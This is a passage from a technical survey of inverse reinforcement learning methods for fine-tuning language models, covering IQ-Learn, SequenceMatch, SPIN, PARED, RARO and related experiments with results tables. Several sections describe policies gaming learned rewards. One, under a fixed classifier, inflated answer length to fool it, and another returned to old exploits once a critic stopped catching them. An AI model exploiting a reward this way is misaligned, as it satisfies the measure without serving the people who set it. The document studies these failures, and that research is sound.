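Here $s$ is the text before a token $a$, $s'$ is that text with $a$ added, and $V(s)=\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$ measures the overall level of the scores. The left-hand term is the SFT loss. The squared term is a temporal-difference penalty, so called because it compares values at consecutive steps. Since $\log\pi(a\mid s)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$, the expression inside the square equals $Q(s,a)-\gamma V(s')$, which is the token's implied reward. The penalty therefore keeps rewards small, and setting $\lambda$ to zero leaves only the SFT loss.

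In SFT, adding the same constant to every score at a position leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the overall level of the scores, $V$, is arbitrary. The penalty ties the level before a token to the level after it, so what the model learns about that token depends on what follows. Training still needs only the recorded demonstrations and no samples from the model.

Suppose experts answer a question with one word, yes 90 percent of the time and no otherwise. Nothing follows the answer, so the final $V$ is zero. SFT trains the model to say yes with probability 0.90, while the penalised objective is lowest at a probability of about 0.87 for $\lambda=0.1$ and 0.78 for $\lambda=0.5$. The penalty is zero when the two recorded answers are equally likely, so it pushes the model towards using all the answers that experts gave. An ordinary entropy bonus spreads out the probabilities too, but it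 also raises the probability of answers that no expert gave.

### What the experiments found

Wulfmeier and colleagues fine-tuned T5 models with 250 million to 3 billion parameters on one-sentence news summaries and on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems. Inverse reinforcement learning scored slightly higher than SFT, with a clearer gain in arithmetic than in summaries. Diversity, measured by how little a model's answers overlapped with one another, improved more. The team also added an entropy bonus to SFT to check whether that alone could produce the variety. Accuracy fell sharply as the bonus grew, and a bonus of 0.1 ruined the large model's performance on summaries.

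They then compared the methods on Gecko, a small model from Google's PaLM 2 family, at several sampling temperatures. This avoids the mistake that made text GANs look better than they were in 2018. IRL scored higher than SFT on arithmetic, summaries of Reddit posts and English-to-German translation, mostly at low temperatures. In the lower-accuracy part of the range, SFT was sometimes as good or better. For translation, with 285 million training examples, the BLEU score on the test set was 32.3 with SFT and 34.8 with IRL at $\lambda=0.05$.

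IRL also kept its advantage over SFT when trained on fractions of the data. On the smallest subsets of the news summaries, SFT overfitted and got worse as training went on, while IRL did not. IRL's gains were larger on datasets with longer answers, as the theory of compounding errors predicts, but the comparison covers only a few datasets, which differ in many other ways.

These are modest results on models that were already small in 2024. The scores mostly measure overlap with a single reference text, and no people judged the output. But the improvements took almost no extra computation. The table gives the times for T5-base, the smallest model.

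| Method | Update | Generating a batch of samples |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 189 ms | not needed |
| Offline IRL (demonstrations only) | 196 ms | not needed |
| Online IRL (adds the model's own text) | 196 ms | 443 ms |
| GAIL | 451 ms | 443 ms |

Offline IRL took 4 percent longer than SFT (about 31 percent on the largest T5), while GAIL with sampling took almost five times as long. The compute needed for nested optimisation can't explain why developers ignore offline IRL, which has no inner loop and generates no text.

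The difficulty of running the adversarial version, GAIL, seems relevant. Wulfmeier and colleagues got it to work on T5 but found it very hard to stabilise on PaLM 2. Part of the difficulty is specific to language, because the model's output determines when the text ends. If the discriminator gives every token a reward of −1, a 50-token answer scores −50 and an empty one scores close to 0, so the model learns to stop at once, whereas with +1 per token it learns never to stop. The researchers used positive rewards, and without an added SFT loss the model often wrote summaries of the maximum length, which lowered their quality. Roboticists meet this problem less often because a walking robot usually has no action that ends the task.

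### What the learned reward measures

A developer might accept a small gain in the policy if the reward itself were useful later. Wulfmeier and colleagues therefore had models answer all the validation prompts and checked whether answers with higher learned rewards also scored better on the usual metrics. They measured this with rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orderings agree perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.

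| Task and metric | IRL reward | Reward read from SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, ROUGE-1 | 0.64 | −0.05 |
| Reddit summaries, ROUGE-2 | 0.41 | −0.04 |
| Translation, BLEU | 0.43 | −0.05 |
| Arithmetic, correct with a calculator | 0.17 | −0.02 |

SFT does badly because its implied reward depends on the level of its raw scores, which is arbitrary. The IRL reward clearly contains some information about quality, at least when quality is measured by overlap with a human summary or translation.

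The learned reward is nearly useless for arithmetic. The metric scores only the final number, while the reward is a sum over every token of the working. With a correlation of 0.17 between the two, the reward would be a poor substitute for the checking program that developers already have for such problems.

The rewards in the table come from the online version of IRL, in which 10 percent of the training mixture was the model's own text. The researchers found that this text was important for getting consistent correlations on all tasks. The informative reward therefore did not come from the version that needs only 4 percent more resources than SFT. The researchers also measured only correlations and did not train a new policy on the reward, which would be a harder test.

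### A model that can only add tokens

Using the model's own text improved the reward and made the answers more varied, but barely improved accuracy. This is surprising if the point of IRL is to teach a model to cope with its own mistakes. Wulfmeier and colleagues explain the result with a toy problem in which an agent has to walk along a row of squares to a goal. One time in ten, the agent randomly does the opposite of the action it chose, which can take it off the row. It can step back onto the row in only one of the problem's two versions. The demonstrations contain no mistakes, so they don't show how to recover.

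Online IRL beat offline IRL by more than 11 percent in success rate when recovery from a mistake was possible, but there was no clear difference when it wasn't. Text generation resembles the version without recovery, because a model that only appends tokens can never return to the text it would have had without the mistake. Swamy and colleagues make the same objection to the classic argument for interactive training.

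The comparison with text is a little too strict, though. A model can't delete a dose it has recommended too early, but it can tell the patient to ignore that dose and first answer a question about kidney disease. That may be a good recovery in a long answer or a chain of reasoning. The toy problem fits best where the exact output matters, as in a translation or a final number.

*SequenceMatch* (Cundy and Ermon, 2023) had already tried letting the model undo its errors, by adding a backspace token that deletes the token before it. In the paper's motivating example, each token has a small chance $\varepsilon$ of making the text unlike anything a human would write. The chance of generating $T$ tokens without such an error is $(1-\varepsilon)^T$, or about 61 percent for 500 tokens and an error rate of one in a thousand. The backspace lets the model delete a bad token instead of having to continue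 from it.

The training method is also based on IQ-Learn, but it uses the model's own text:

1. Insert random wrong tokens into some demonstrations, each followed by a backspace, so that the model sees how the new token works.
2. Let the model write its own texts and store them. Training reuses stored texts several times to save computation.
3. Update the raw scores on demonstrations and stored texts together, with a loss that penalises straying from human text more heavily than the SFT loss does.

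If the backspace is removed and one of the loss's settings approaches zero, the objective becomes a version of SFT that gives later tokens less weight.

Cundy and Ermon fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Their method beat SFT on addition and subtraction in various number bases, with 5,000 training questions, but the advantage was small unless the training data contained wrong tokens to delete. When they put a wrong digit at the start of a solution, the model deleted it in all four examples they printed, although the final answer wasn't always right. In a French translation, it wrote "call", deleted it and continued with "rentrait".

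Results on other tasks were less clear. The table gives averages with the reported uncertainty. The multiplication and translation rows use the setting with the most inserted errors. A higher MAUVE score means that a collection of generated texts more closely resembles human text.

| Task | SFT | SFT with backspace examples | SequenceMatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication, accuracy | 0.49 ± 0.04 | 0.50 ± 0.03 | 0.56 ± 0.04 |
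| English to French, BLEU | 31 ± 2 | 34 ± 2 | 36 ± 4 |
| Web text, MAUVE | 0.85 ± 0.03 | 0.84 ± 0.02 | 0.91 ± 0.02 |

Adding the backspace to SFT made little difference on web text, so the improvement there came from the new loss and the model's own samples, possibly in combination with the backspace. A simpler method that penalises repetition scored 0.89 on the same measure, close to SequenceMatch. SequenceMatch also took over five times as long per update as SFT on web text. It is the most direct attempt to let a language model undo its errors, but its gains are too uncertain to clearly justify the extra training time.

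### When checking is easier than writing

So far the same network has supplied both the reward and the policy, so the reward has been about as complicated as the policy. Swamy and colleagues argue that a learned reward helps when it can be much simpler than the policy. For example, you can recognise a good path through a maze by checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but to walk the maze you have to know the right direction at every square. Similarly, a short list of checks might catch most unsafe answers about ibuprofen, but writing a good answer also means choosing hundreds of words well.

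If a network learns simple rules from fewer examples than complicated ones, fitting a reward first narrows the search to policies that are optimal for some simple reward. Reinforcement learning then finds the right one among them, whereas SFT has to search through all policies. Ng and Russell made a similar argument for IRL in 2000, but they assumed far fewer possible rewards than policies. Today the reward and policy networks are usually the same size, so Swamy and colleagues rely instead on the tendency of training to find simple solutions.

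They tested the idea on comparisons and extended it to demonstrations by analogy. The task was again to summarise Reddit posts, using the open Pythia models. They trained one group of models with DPO on recorded comparisons. For the other group, they fitted a reward model to the same comparisons, had the policy write 25 summaries of each post, and used DPO on the summaries that the reward model ranked highest and lowest. Both groups started from the same SFT model and used the same settings.

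With GPT-4o as judge, the models that used a reward model had a win rate 10 to 12 points higher, whether they trained on all the comparisons or only a fraction. This seems odd at first, because the recorded data already contained all the human judgments, and sampling from the policy can't create new ones.

Several further results fit the explanation that checking is simpler:

- A reward model much smaller than the policy chose the best of several summaries almost as well as one of the same size.
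- Nearly tripling the number of prompts on which the policy wrote summaries barely helped, so the advantage didn't come from the quantity of samples.
- When the task was to write a two-word summary, which is about as easy to write as to check, the advantage fell to 1 point at most.
- When the reward was overlap with a human reference summary, the advantage disappeared. To check such a summary one has to know the reference, and anyone who knows it can simply copy it.

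The last two tests are less decisive than they look. Two-word summaries leave little room for any method to improve, and a reward model that has to memorise reference summaries may be a bad reward model. Swamy and colleagues claim only that, of the explanations they considered, they found the least evidence against this one. This explanation also implies that the advantage should vanish with unlimited data, since enough examples would teach the policy directly.

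Results from rewards learned from comparisons may also not carry over to rewards learned from demonstrations. An annotator who compares two summaries by the same model shows which differences between them matter. Physicians' answers differ from a model's in length, tone and punctuation as well as in safety, and nothing in the data marks safety as the important difference. A reward network that tends to learn simple rules could identify physicians' answers by their shorter sentences. Training a model on that reward would shorten its sentences without correcting its dosing errors.

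## 2024 to 2026: reward models built from demonstrations and the model's own answers

In 2024, several groups began building reward models for chatbots from demonstrations, despite the risk of rewarding style instead of substance. They paired each expert answer with the chatbot's own answer to the same prompt, fitted a reward model to the pairs, and used it to train the chatbot or to choose among its answers.

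### Alternating between reward and policy

In *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) asked why developers fit rewards to comparisons but not to demonstrations. They started from the two-level problem of IRL, in which the policy must always be the best one for the current reward.

Solving a two-level problem usually requires second derivatives, which take far too much computation for a language model. Li and colleagues show that this one reduces to the nested form of maximum-entropy IRL, with a KL penalty in place of the entropy bonus, so a developer can instead alternate between updating the reward and training the policy.

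As written, the reward update could keep widening the gap between the scores of demonstrations and the model's answers without limit. Zeng and colleagues therefore suggest minimising $-\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y)-r_\phi(x,y')\big)$, where $y$ is a demonstration and $y'$ is the model's own answer. This is RLHF's comparison loss with the demonstration as the winner of every pair. Li and colleagues estimate that the method takes about as much computing time as RLHF, or as two SFT runs plus generating an answer to each prompt.

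They argue that IRL is also less extreme than SFT. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, the reference policy is uniform, and only the third answer is demonstrated. SFT gives that answer a probability of 1. If the reward must lie between 0 and $R$, and $R/\beta$ is 2, IRL gives the third answer 0.79 and each of the others 0.11. (The paper's formula mistakenly doubles the probabilities of the other two.) This difference depends on the cap on the reward, because without it IRL would also push the third answer's probability toward 1.

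In their main test of an explicit reward, Li and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model with a separate 1-billion-parameter reward model. They fitted the reward once, on the whole dataset, and then trained the policy on it. This single round beat SFT, so even alternating between the two steps, the form of nested optimisation that takes less compute, wasn't necessary here.

The test also relied on preference data, though. Its 10,000 "demonstrations" were preferred answers from Anthropic's comparison dataset that an existing reward model, built to predict human preferences, had ranked highest. The same model then scored the results.

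### Self-play without a separate reward

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, arrived at a near relative of this method by thinking of training as a game between a model and its earlier self. The earlier version answers the prompts in the SFT dataset, and the new version learns to prefer the dataset's answers. Their method, SPIN, applies the DPO loss to these pairs, with the earlier version $\pi_t$ as the reference policy:

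$$-\log\sigma\Big(\lambda\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}-\lambda\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)}{\pi_t(y'\mid x)}\Big)$$

The new model then becomes the opponent for the next round. Zeng and colleagues derive the same loss from IRL by substituting DPO's implicit reward into the reward step and dropping the requirement that the policy be optimal.

A simplified SPIN reduces to SFT plus noise. The real one escapes that result because it keeps using answers from the start of the round while the model changes, and because $\sigma$ gives more weight to pairs that the model still ranks wrongly. If the model is flexible enough, the best outcome of a round is

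$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

where $p$ is the distribution of the demonstrations. Take a uniform model and three answers that experts give with frequencies 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With $\lambda=1$ the model reaches those frequencies in a single round. With $\lambda=2$ it moves to 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19, then to 0.54, 0.32 and 0.14. It stops improving once it matches the demonstrations, which is also where a perfect SFT run would end. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this ceiling, so any advantage over SFT has to come from how a real, imperfect model gets there.

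The SPIN experiments started from a 7-billion-parameter model already trained with SFT on the UltraChat dialogues, and reused 50,000 prompts from that dataset. In one example, a user asks how people in Southampton commute. The SFT model gives precise percentages that are probably invented. After one round of SPIN, the model responds that it has no current data and describes the options in words.

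The model's average on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a set of six tests of knowledge and reasoning, rose from 58.14 to 63.16 over four rounds. More SFT on the same data added less than 1 percent. After the first round, the model did about as well as one trained with DPO on 62,000 comparisons labelled by GPT-4, and after the second it did better. Chen and colleagues describe the SFT data as human-annotated, but it came from UltraChat, which OpenAI's models wrote, so the model was learning from a stronger model.

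Li and colleagues tested a generalisation of SPIN that refreshes the model's answers more often. The table shows leaderboard averages for two models.

| Passes over the data | Times the model wrote new answers | 1.4B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 37.27 | 59.48 |
| 2 | 1 (SPIN) | 37.35 | 60.32 |
| 2 | 5 | 37.36 | 60.71 |
| 2 | 8 | 37.43 | 59.85 |
| 4 | 2 (SPIN) | 37.18 | 61.02 |
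| 4 | 10 | 37.69 | 61.03 |
| 4 | 16 | 37.57 | 60.25 |

Fresher answers helped the 7B model a little at first and then hurt it. The best setting beat SPIN by 0.01 points. Two rounds of SPIN added 1.5 points in this experiment, whereas Chen and colleagues reported 4 points for two rounds on the same starting model. Gains of this size evidently vary a lot between research groups.

Zeng and colleagues compared SPIN with full IRL, which uses a separate reward model, on a similar 7B model. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions, the SFT model scored 5.37. SPIN reached 6.16 after one round but dropped to 3.29 after two. IRL reached 6.33 and then 6.60. SPIN's drop suggests that a separate reward model makes training steadier, but it may just reflect poor settings, since Chen and colleagues had brought SPIN to 6.78 without a similar drop.

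Zeng and colleagues fitted one reward model to both demonstrations and comparisons. Its average accuracy on RewardBench, which tests how well reward models rank answers, was 72.63 percent, compared with 71.15 percent for a model fitted to comparisons alone. Accuracy rose by 7.5 points on reasoning and fell by about 1 point on difficult chat questions. This is probably the easiest way for a developer who already runs RLHF to use demonstrations in a reward, though the average gain is small.

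### Why the classifier learns style

All of these methods have a problem because the demonstrations and the model's answers have different authors. Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *Inverse-RLignment*, point out that a classifier trained on such pairs learns to identify the author. If GPT-4 wrote the demonstrations, the classifier may recognise them more reliably by a frequently used verb or bulleted lists than by the quality of their advice.

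Using the SFT model's answers as the negative examples makes this worse. SFT has already removed many of the differences in quality, so the remaining differences are even more likely to be in style.

Sun and van der Schaar therefore leave the demonstrations out of the reward model's training data. They fine-tune the model on the demonstrations, then train the classifier to tell the SFT model's answers from the initial model's. Both sets of answers come from versions of the same network and differ mainly because of what it learned in SFT. The reward is the classifier's output before the final $\sigma$.

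An ideal classifier of this kind has a simple formula:

$$r(x,y)=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y\mid x)}$$

A developer could compute this directly from the two models' probabilities, without training a classifier. The result is DPO's implicit reward with the initial model as the reference and $\beta=1$. Choosing the answer with the highest reward amplifies the changes SFT made to the model. If SFT made the model both safer and wordier, the reward favours safer and wordier answers. The method removes the differences in style that the model couldn't learn from the demonstrations, but keeps those it learned.

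The experiments used GPT-4's answers as demonstrations, about 25,600 for a harmlessness task with GPT-2 and 42,700 for a helpfulness task with the 2-billion-parameter Gemma. The classifier trained to distinguish the SFT model's answers from the initial model's chose better responses than either classifier trained on the demonstrations. Sun and van der Schaar then had the SFT model write several answers to each prompt, used a reward model to choose one, and used GPT-4 as the judge.

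| Task and opponent | New reward won | Tie | New reward lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, against plain SFT | 67.7% | 14.7% | 17.6% |
| Harmlessness, against a reward from human comparisons | 42.2% | 35.1% | 22.7% |
| Helpfulness, against plain SFT | 93.2% | 3.9% | 2.9% |
| Helpfulness, against a reward from human comparisons | 31.8% | 29.8% | 38.3% |

A reward learned without comparisons thus did about as well as one learned from them, better on one task and slightly worse on the other. But GPT-4 both wrote the demonstrations and judged the results, so it may have favoured answers that resembled its own. Sun and van der Schaar also didn't train a policy on the reward, which would have been a much harder test of it than choosing among answers.

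### Eight named features

Another way to keep a classifier from learning style is to leave style out of its input. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) reduces each answer to eight numbers before passing it to the classifier. Two are scores for helpfulness and harmlessness from an AI judge, Gemma 3 27B, and one is the answer's length. The other five measure how much of the answer belongs to each of five topics, which a standard word-counting method finds automatically.

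The classifier in their method, PARED, is a logistic regression on these features, their squares and their pairwise products. It has 44 weights and a constant, few enough for a person to read. The reward is $\log D$, where $D$ is the estimated probability that the expert wrote the answer. Like GAIL, PARED keeps refitting the weights against the model's recent answers as the model changes.

GPT-5.1 wrote the 4,000 demonstrations by answering 2,000 prompts twice, once for adults and once for children. Each audience had its own classifier. The experiment trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which its developer had already post-trained. Another AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared each trained model with its starting point. The table shows the trained models' win rates, excluding ties, and includes a repeat of the experiment on a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model.

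| Training | Qwen, 4,000 demonstrations | Qwen, 500 demonstrations | Gemma, 4,000 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 79.0% | 57.9% | 50.1% |
| PARED | 72.1% | 64.6% | 51.7% |
| Reinforcement learning on the AI judge's two scores | 72.4% | – | 68.4% |
| SFT, then DPO | 82.0% | – | 54.2% |
| SFT, then the AI judge's two scores | 73.8% | – | 75.9% |
| SFT, then PARED | 85.8% | 65.5% | 61.8% |

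With 4,000 demonstrations, PARED alone did worse than SFT, but it improved the Qwen model when applied after SFT. The DPO row uses the demonstrations as preferred answers and the model's own answers as rejected ones, much like one round of SPIN. The margins of error for DPO and PARED overlap. With 500 demonstrations, PARED alone beat SFT, which fits the idea that learning a simple reward takes less data than learning a policy.

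The rows for the AI judge's scores are the most relevant to whether it is worth learning a reward model from the demonstrations. This method uses two of PARED's features directly, with equal weights, and learns nothing from the demonstrations. On the original Qwen model, it worked as well as PARED. After SFT it did much worse, so in that case the demonstrations helped to weight the features. But on Gemma, the judge's scores alone beat PARED by 14 points after SFT and by 17 without it.

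In PARED, one AI model wrote the expert answers and another supplied the two features that measure quality most directly, so the reward doesn't rest on human demonstrations. A developer with access to such models can also ask them to grade or compare answers, which makes PARED less attractive than it would be to someone who has only physicians' answers.

### A good classifier and a weak selector

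Before training any policy, Wiliński and colleagues tested the reward as a way of choosing answers. The classifier had to separate GPT-5.1's answers from those of GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model. Its AUC, the chance that it scores a random GPT-5.1 answer above a random GPT-OSS-20B answer, was 0.83 for adults and 0.91 for children, where guessing gives 0.5. The researchers then had GPT-OSS-20B write 16 answers to each prompt and compared the highest-scoring one with another chosen at random. The highest-scoring answer won only 58.2 percent of the time, and for adults alone the result was within the margin of error of 50 percent.

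These two tests measure different abilities. Suppose every GPT-5.1 answer has more than 600 tokens and every GPT-OSS answer has fewer than 500. Length alone would then give an AUC of 1, but it wouldn't help pick the best of 16 GPT-OSS answers. The researchers also had GPT-5.1 write both sets of answers, one with the instructions used for the demonstrations and one with neutral instructions. The AUC fell to 0.68, so much of the original separation probably came from the difference between the two models. The 16 candidates were also rather similar, which left less to gain from choosing the best one.

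Sun and van der Schaar had described this weakness, and naming the features doesn't fix it. High accuracy at recognising experts is only weak evidence that the reward will rank the model's own answers well, which is necessary for training.

### What happens when the reward stays fixed

Naming the features made one failure easy to diagnose. Wiliński and colleagues fitted the classifier once, after SFT, and trained the policy on it without refitting. The average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, though the demonstrations averaged 532. The AUC fell to 0.08, meaning the classifier now almost always rated the model's answers as more expert than the expert's. It did so because it gave large positive weights to length. The model's win rate against its starting point was 58.1 percent, down from 79.0 percent after SFT.

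With regular refitting, the average length stayed near 650 tokens and the win rate reached 85.8 percent. This is the strongest evidence among these methods that the reward needs refitting as the policy changes. But without length among the features, the fixed reward reached 83.7 percent and the refitted one 84.6 percent, a difference well within the noise. A developer who knows which shortcut the model will take can remove it and keep the reward fixed. For a reward network that takes raw text as input, developers have no list of shortcuts to remove.

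Wiliński and colleagues saw no instability when they alternated the updates, whereas Wulfmeier and colleagues struggled to stabilise GAIL on PaLM 2. Wiliński and colleagues' classifier has only 45 parameters, so it can't change much from one update to the next. It is far smaller than the critics in RARO and VARL, two other recent methods that train a critic and a policy together on expert answers.

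One measurement casts doubt on whether PARED works by imitation. The model's features were already close to those of the demonstrations after SFT, and PARED moved them further away, from 0.0075 to 0.0236 on a standard measure of the distance between distributions. The AI judge preferred the answers after PARED, even though they resembled the expert's less in the features that PARED compares. Part of the gain may therefore reflect the judge's stylistic preferences, a possibility the researchers raise.

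### Recovering the reward of a trained model

In *Inverse-RLignment*, the contrast between a model before and after training yields a reward for further training. The same contrast can also help researchers work out what a finished model learned to do. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Jagota and colleagues (2024) tested this on models whose reward they knew. They used reinforcement learning to train two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to write less toxic text, and a toxicity classifier supplied the reward.

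They then tried to recover the classifier from the models' behaviour alone. For each prompt, they took one answer from the trained model and one from the model before this training, and fitted a new reward network to score the first above the second. If $x$ is the first score minus the second, the loss is $-x$ when the order is right and $-2x$ when it is wrong, so mistakes count double. Both sets of answers already existed, so they needed no inner loop.

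The best recovered reward distinguished toxic from non-toxic text with 80.4 percent accuracy for the smaller model and 78.2 percent for the larger. The test only concerned toxicity, although the paper's abstract describes the result as accuracy in predicting human preferences.

Joselowitz and colleagues also used the recovered rewards to train new models. On a standard set of prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, the small model's rate of toxic answers was 12.4 percent before reinforcement learning, 4.1 percent after training with the original reward and 3.5 percent with the recovered one. For the larger model the rates were 23.7, 23.5 and 24.7 percent, so training with the recovered reward slightly increased its rate of toxic answers.

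The results show that a model's outputs can carry usable information about the reward used to train it, at least for a tiny model and a single, simple reward. But repeated runs with identical settings gave accuracies from below 30 percent to above 80 percent for the smaller model. If toxic and non-toxic texts are equally common, a reward with 30 percent accuracy usually scores the toxic text higher, which is nearly the reverse of the goal. Joselowitz and colleagues could pick out the good runs because they knew the true reward. Someone auditing a model with an unknown reward could not do this. The recovered scores also correlated only weakly with the true reward, even where the accuracy was high.

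Even a perfect recovery would identify the reward used in training, which may differ from what the model learned to pursue. A model trained against toxicity might have learned to avoid insults, or just to avoid a list of rude words, and both could produce the same answers to these prompts. Finding a reward that fits the behaviour also doesn't show that the model has a goal, since every language model is the optimal policy for some token-level reward. A more informative test would be whether the recovered reward predicts the model's answers in situations unlike those used to fit it, such as when a user asks for an insulting joke that contains no rude words.

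## 2025 to 2026: policies and critics trained together on expert answers

Most of the models in the experiments so far answered a prompt directly. Reasoning models write out their working before answering, often at great length. Researchers reconsidered IRL for training these models because expert answers rarely include the reasoning behind them.

### Reasoning the expert never wrote down

A physician who answers a question about ibuprofen may have considered and rejected several other drugs, but the dataset contains only the prompt $x$ and the final answer $y$. A reasoning model writes a trace $z$ before its answer, so the probability of giving the physician's answer is a sum over everything it might have thought on the way:

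$$\pi(y\mid x)=\sum_{z}\pi(z\mid x)\,\pi(y\mid x,z)$$

Maximum likelihood training tries to raise this sum, which has far too many terms to compute. Sampling doesn't help much. If one trace in 1,000 leads the model to the expert's answer, a developer who samples 16 traces has a 98 percent chance of finding none that do, and then learns nothing about which traces to encourage.

Developers can work around this by running SFT on the bare answers, which trains the model to skip the reasoning, or by asking a model to invent a rationale for each expert answer and running SFT on the result. They can also use reinforcement learning with $\log\pi(y\mid x,z)$ as the reward, so that a trace scores well if it makes the expert's answer probable. The average of this reward is a lower bound on the log-likelihood, but it gives credit only for the expert's exact words, and even good reasoning can't make one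 particular wording of medical advice very likely.

Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, use IRL instead. Their reward scores the answer and ignores the trace. With a KL penalty, the best policy is then

$$\pi^{*}(z,y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z,y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The reward doesn't depend on $z$, so summing both sides over all traces gives the usual formula for the best policy over answers. The maximum-entropy gradient therefore keeps the same form, and a developer can estimate it from the experts' answers and the policy's own. The policy may use any reasoning that leads to those answers.

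The training objective is still the likelihood of the demonstrations, as in SFT. But when the reasoning is hidden, SFT has no practical way to maximize that likelihood, so the proof that IRL and SFT produce the same model matters less in practice. This argument is most important for tasks without a checker, since RLVR can handle the others.

### One model in two roles

Cai and colleagues call their method RARO. It trains a policy together with a critic, a discriminator that is itself a language model and reasons before it decides. Both are the same network with different prompts. On mathematics problems, training repeats these steps:

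1. The policy writes 16 attempts at each question, each with its own reasoning.
2. The critic sees the question, the expert's answer and one of the policy's answers, without the policy's reasoning. It names the better answer or declares a tie.
3. The critic earns 1 for naming the expert's answer and 0.55 for a tie. The policy earns 1 if the critic names its answer and 0.6 for a tie.
4. An algorithm called GRPO updates the shared network for both roles at once. It reinforces the attempts that scored above the average of their group.

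TextGAIL's discriminator also compared a human text with a generated one, but it had no tie option. Without one, the critic has to pick between two equally good answers, and the policy's reward becomes random. A tie gives the policy a fixed reward of 0.6. A critic that picks correctly with probability $p$ receives an average reward of $p$, so it does better to choose a tie unless $p$ is above 0.55. After about 150 training steps, the critic chose a tie in roughly 70 percent of cases.

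Half of the critic's pairs come from a replay buffer of all the policy's earlier answers. Without the buffer, the policy can return to an old exploit once the critic no longer detects it.

The derivation assumes a reward for each single answer, so the likelihood argument does not strictly apply to the pairwise critic. Cai and colleagues also tried a critic that judged answers one at a time, but it trained less well. As the policy improved, that critic had less and less information to judge by, and its rewards became noisy.

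The critic also brings relevant ability from pretraining. For mathematics, it is prompted to pick the correct answer of two, rather than the one the expert wrote, and a pretrained model can already work out that $(45-23)+(20/10)$ makes 24. The reward therefore combines this ability with what the critic learned from the demonstrations, and the experiments don't separate the two.

### Puzzles, mathematics and poems

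The tests used Qwen2.5 models that had not learned to reason at length. In Countdown, the model has to combine four numbers to make 24. GPT-5 wrote the expert solutions. DeepMath is a collection of about 103,000 mathematics problems. The third task used about 40,000 poems from the Poetry Foundation. GPT-5 wrote a prompt for each, and the original poem served as the expert answer. GPT-5 also judged the model's poems, and the last column shows how often it preferred them to the originals.

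| Method | Countdown, 1.5B | DeepMath, 1.5B | DeepMath, 3B | DeepMath, 7B | Poems, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.0% | 29.6% | 39.4% | 44.2% | 1.2% |
| SFT | 40.7% | 35.7% | 39.0% | 42.3% | 5.9% |
| SFT with invented rationales | 12.5% | 34.5% | 32.3% | 48.6% | 5.1% |
| Repeated DPO, expert answer preferred | 40.4% | 33.0% | 34.2% | 36.9% | 5.1% |
| Probability of the expert's answer as reward | 2.2% | 37.7% | 43.1% | 49.3% | 3.9% |
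| RARO | 54.4% | 41.3% | 49.1% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| RLVR | 57.7% | 50.9% | 55.8% | 66.2% | – |

RARO nearly matched RLVR on Countdown. On DeepMath at 7 billion parameters, it closed about half of the gap between RLVR and the best method without a checker. This difference makes sense if the critic works by checking answers, because one line of arithmetic is enough to check a Countdown answer, but checking a DeepMath answer often means solving the problem.

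SFT on bare answers didn't help the two larger models on DeepMath, as expected if it teaches them to skip the reasoning. DeepMath also includes worked reasoning, but Cai and colleagues discarded it because their method doesn't use it, so their comparison applies to developers who have only the answers. A developer with good worked solutions would run SFT on those and might do much better.

The policy learned to search. Given 19, 11, 48 and 6, it tried 19 expressions that failed before it found $48/(19-(11+6))$. Its accuracy on Countdown rose from 33.1 percent with a limit of 256 tokens to 61.3 percent with 4,096, while SFT stayed at 40.7 percent whatever the limit. (With 256 tokens, then, SFT was the better method.)

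On poems, the win rate grew with model size, from 7.8 percent to 17.2 percent and then 25.0 percent, or about 64 of 256 test poems. GPT-5 judged these comparisons, and human readers of poetry may judge them differently.

The critic stays useful after training, unlike GAIL's discriminator. Cai and colleagues had the 7-billion-parameter policy write 16 answers to each DeepMath problem, then used the critic to choose one through a knockout tournament. This raised accuracy from 57.8 to 68.4 percent.

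### Removing one part at a time

To see which parts of RARO mattered, the researchers removed them one by one and retrained the smallest model on DeepMath.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 41.3% |
| Separate networks for policy and critic | 39.4% |
| No tie option | 38.6% |
| Critic judges one answer at a time | 36.9% |
| Critic doesn't reason | 35.9% |
| No replay buffer | 35.4% |

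Each figure has a standard deviation of about 1.9 points, so the first two losses could be noise. The last two versions did no better than SFT, which scored 35.7 percent. Without reasoning, the critic always output a tie, so the policy received no training signal. Without the replay buffer, the critic's reward began to fluctuate widely after about 300 steps, and the critic eventually output only ties as well.

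This looks a lot like TextGAIL, which also failed without its stabilising techniques. But once all its parts were in place, RARO wasn't sensitive to the exact settings. Changing the critic's reward for a tie from 0.55 to 0.52 or 0.60 moved validation accuracy by about a point.

### Scoring the reasoning itself

When experts do write down their reasoning, a critic can evaluate that too. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) adapted adversarial IRL for this purpose in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, R-AIRL, trains a critic that scores each token of a worked solution. The policy can receive the score at the last token only (sparse), at every fifteenth token, or at every token (dense).

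To keep the critic from learning the expert's style, Fanconi and colleagues include solutions from both the expert and the policy among the good examples and among the bad ones. The good examples are the expert's solutions and any policy solutions whose final answers match the expert's. The bad examples are the policy's other solutions and expert solutions with errors deliberately inserted, such as a changed number or a plus turned into a minus.

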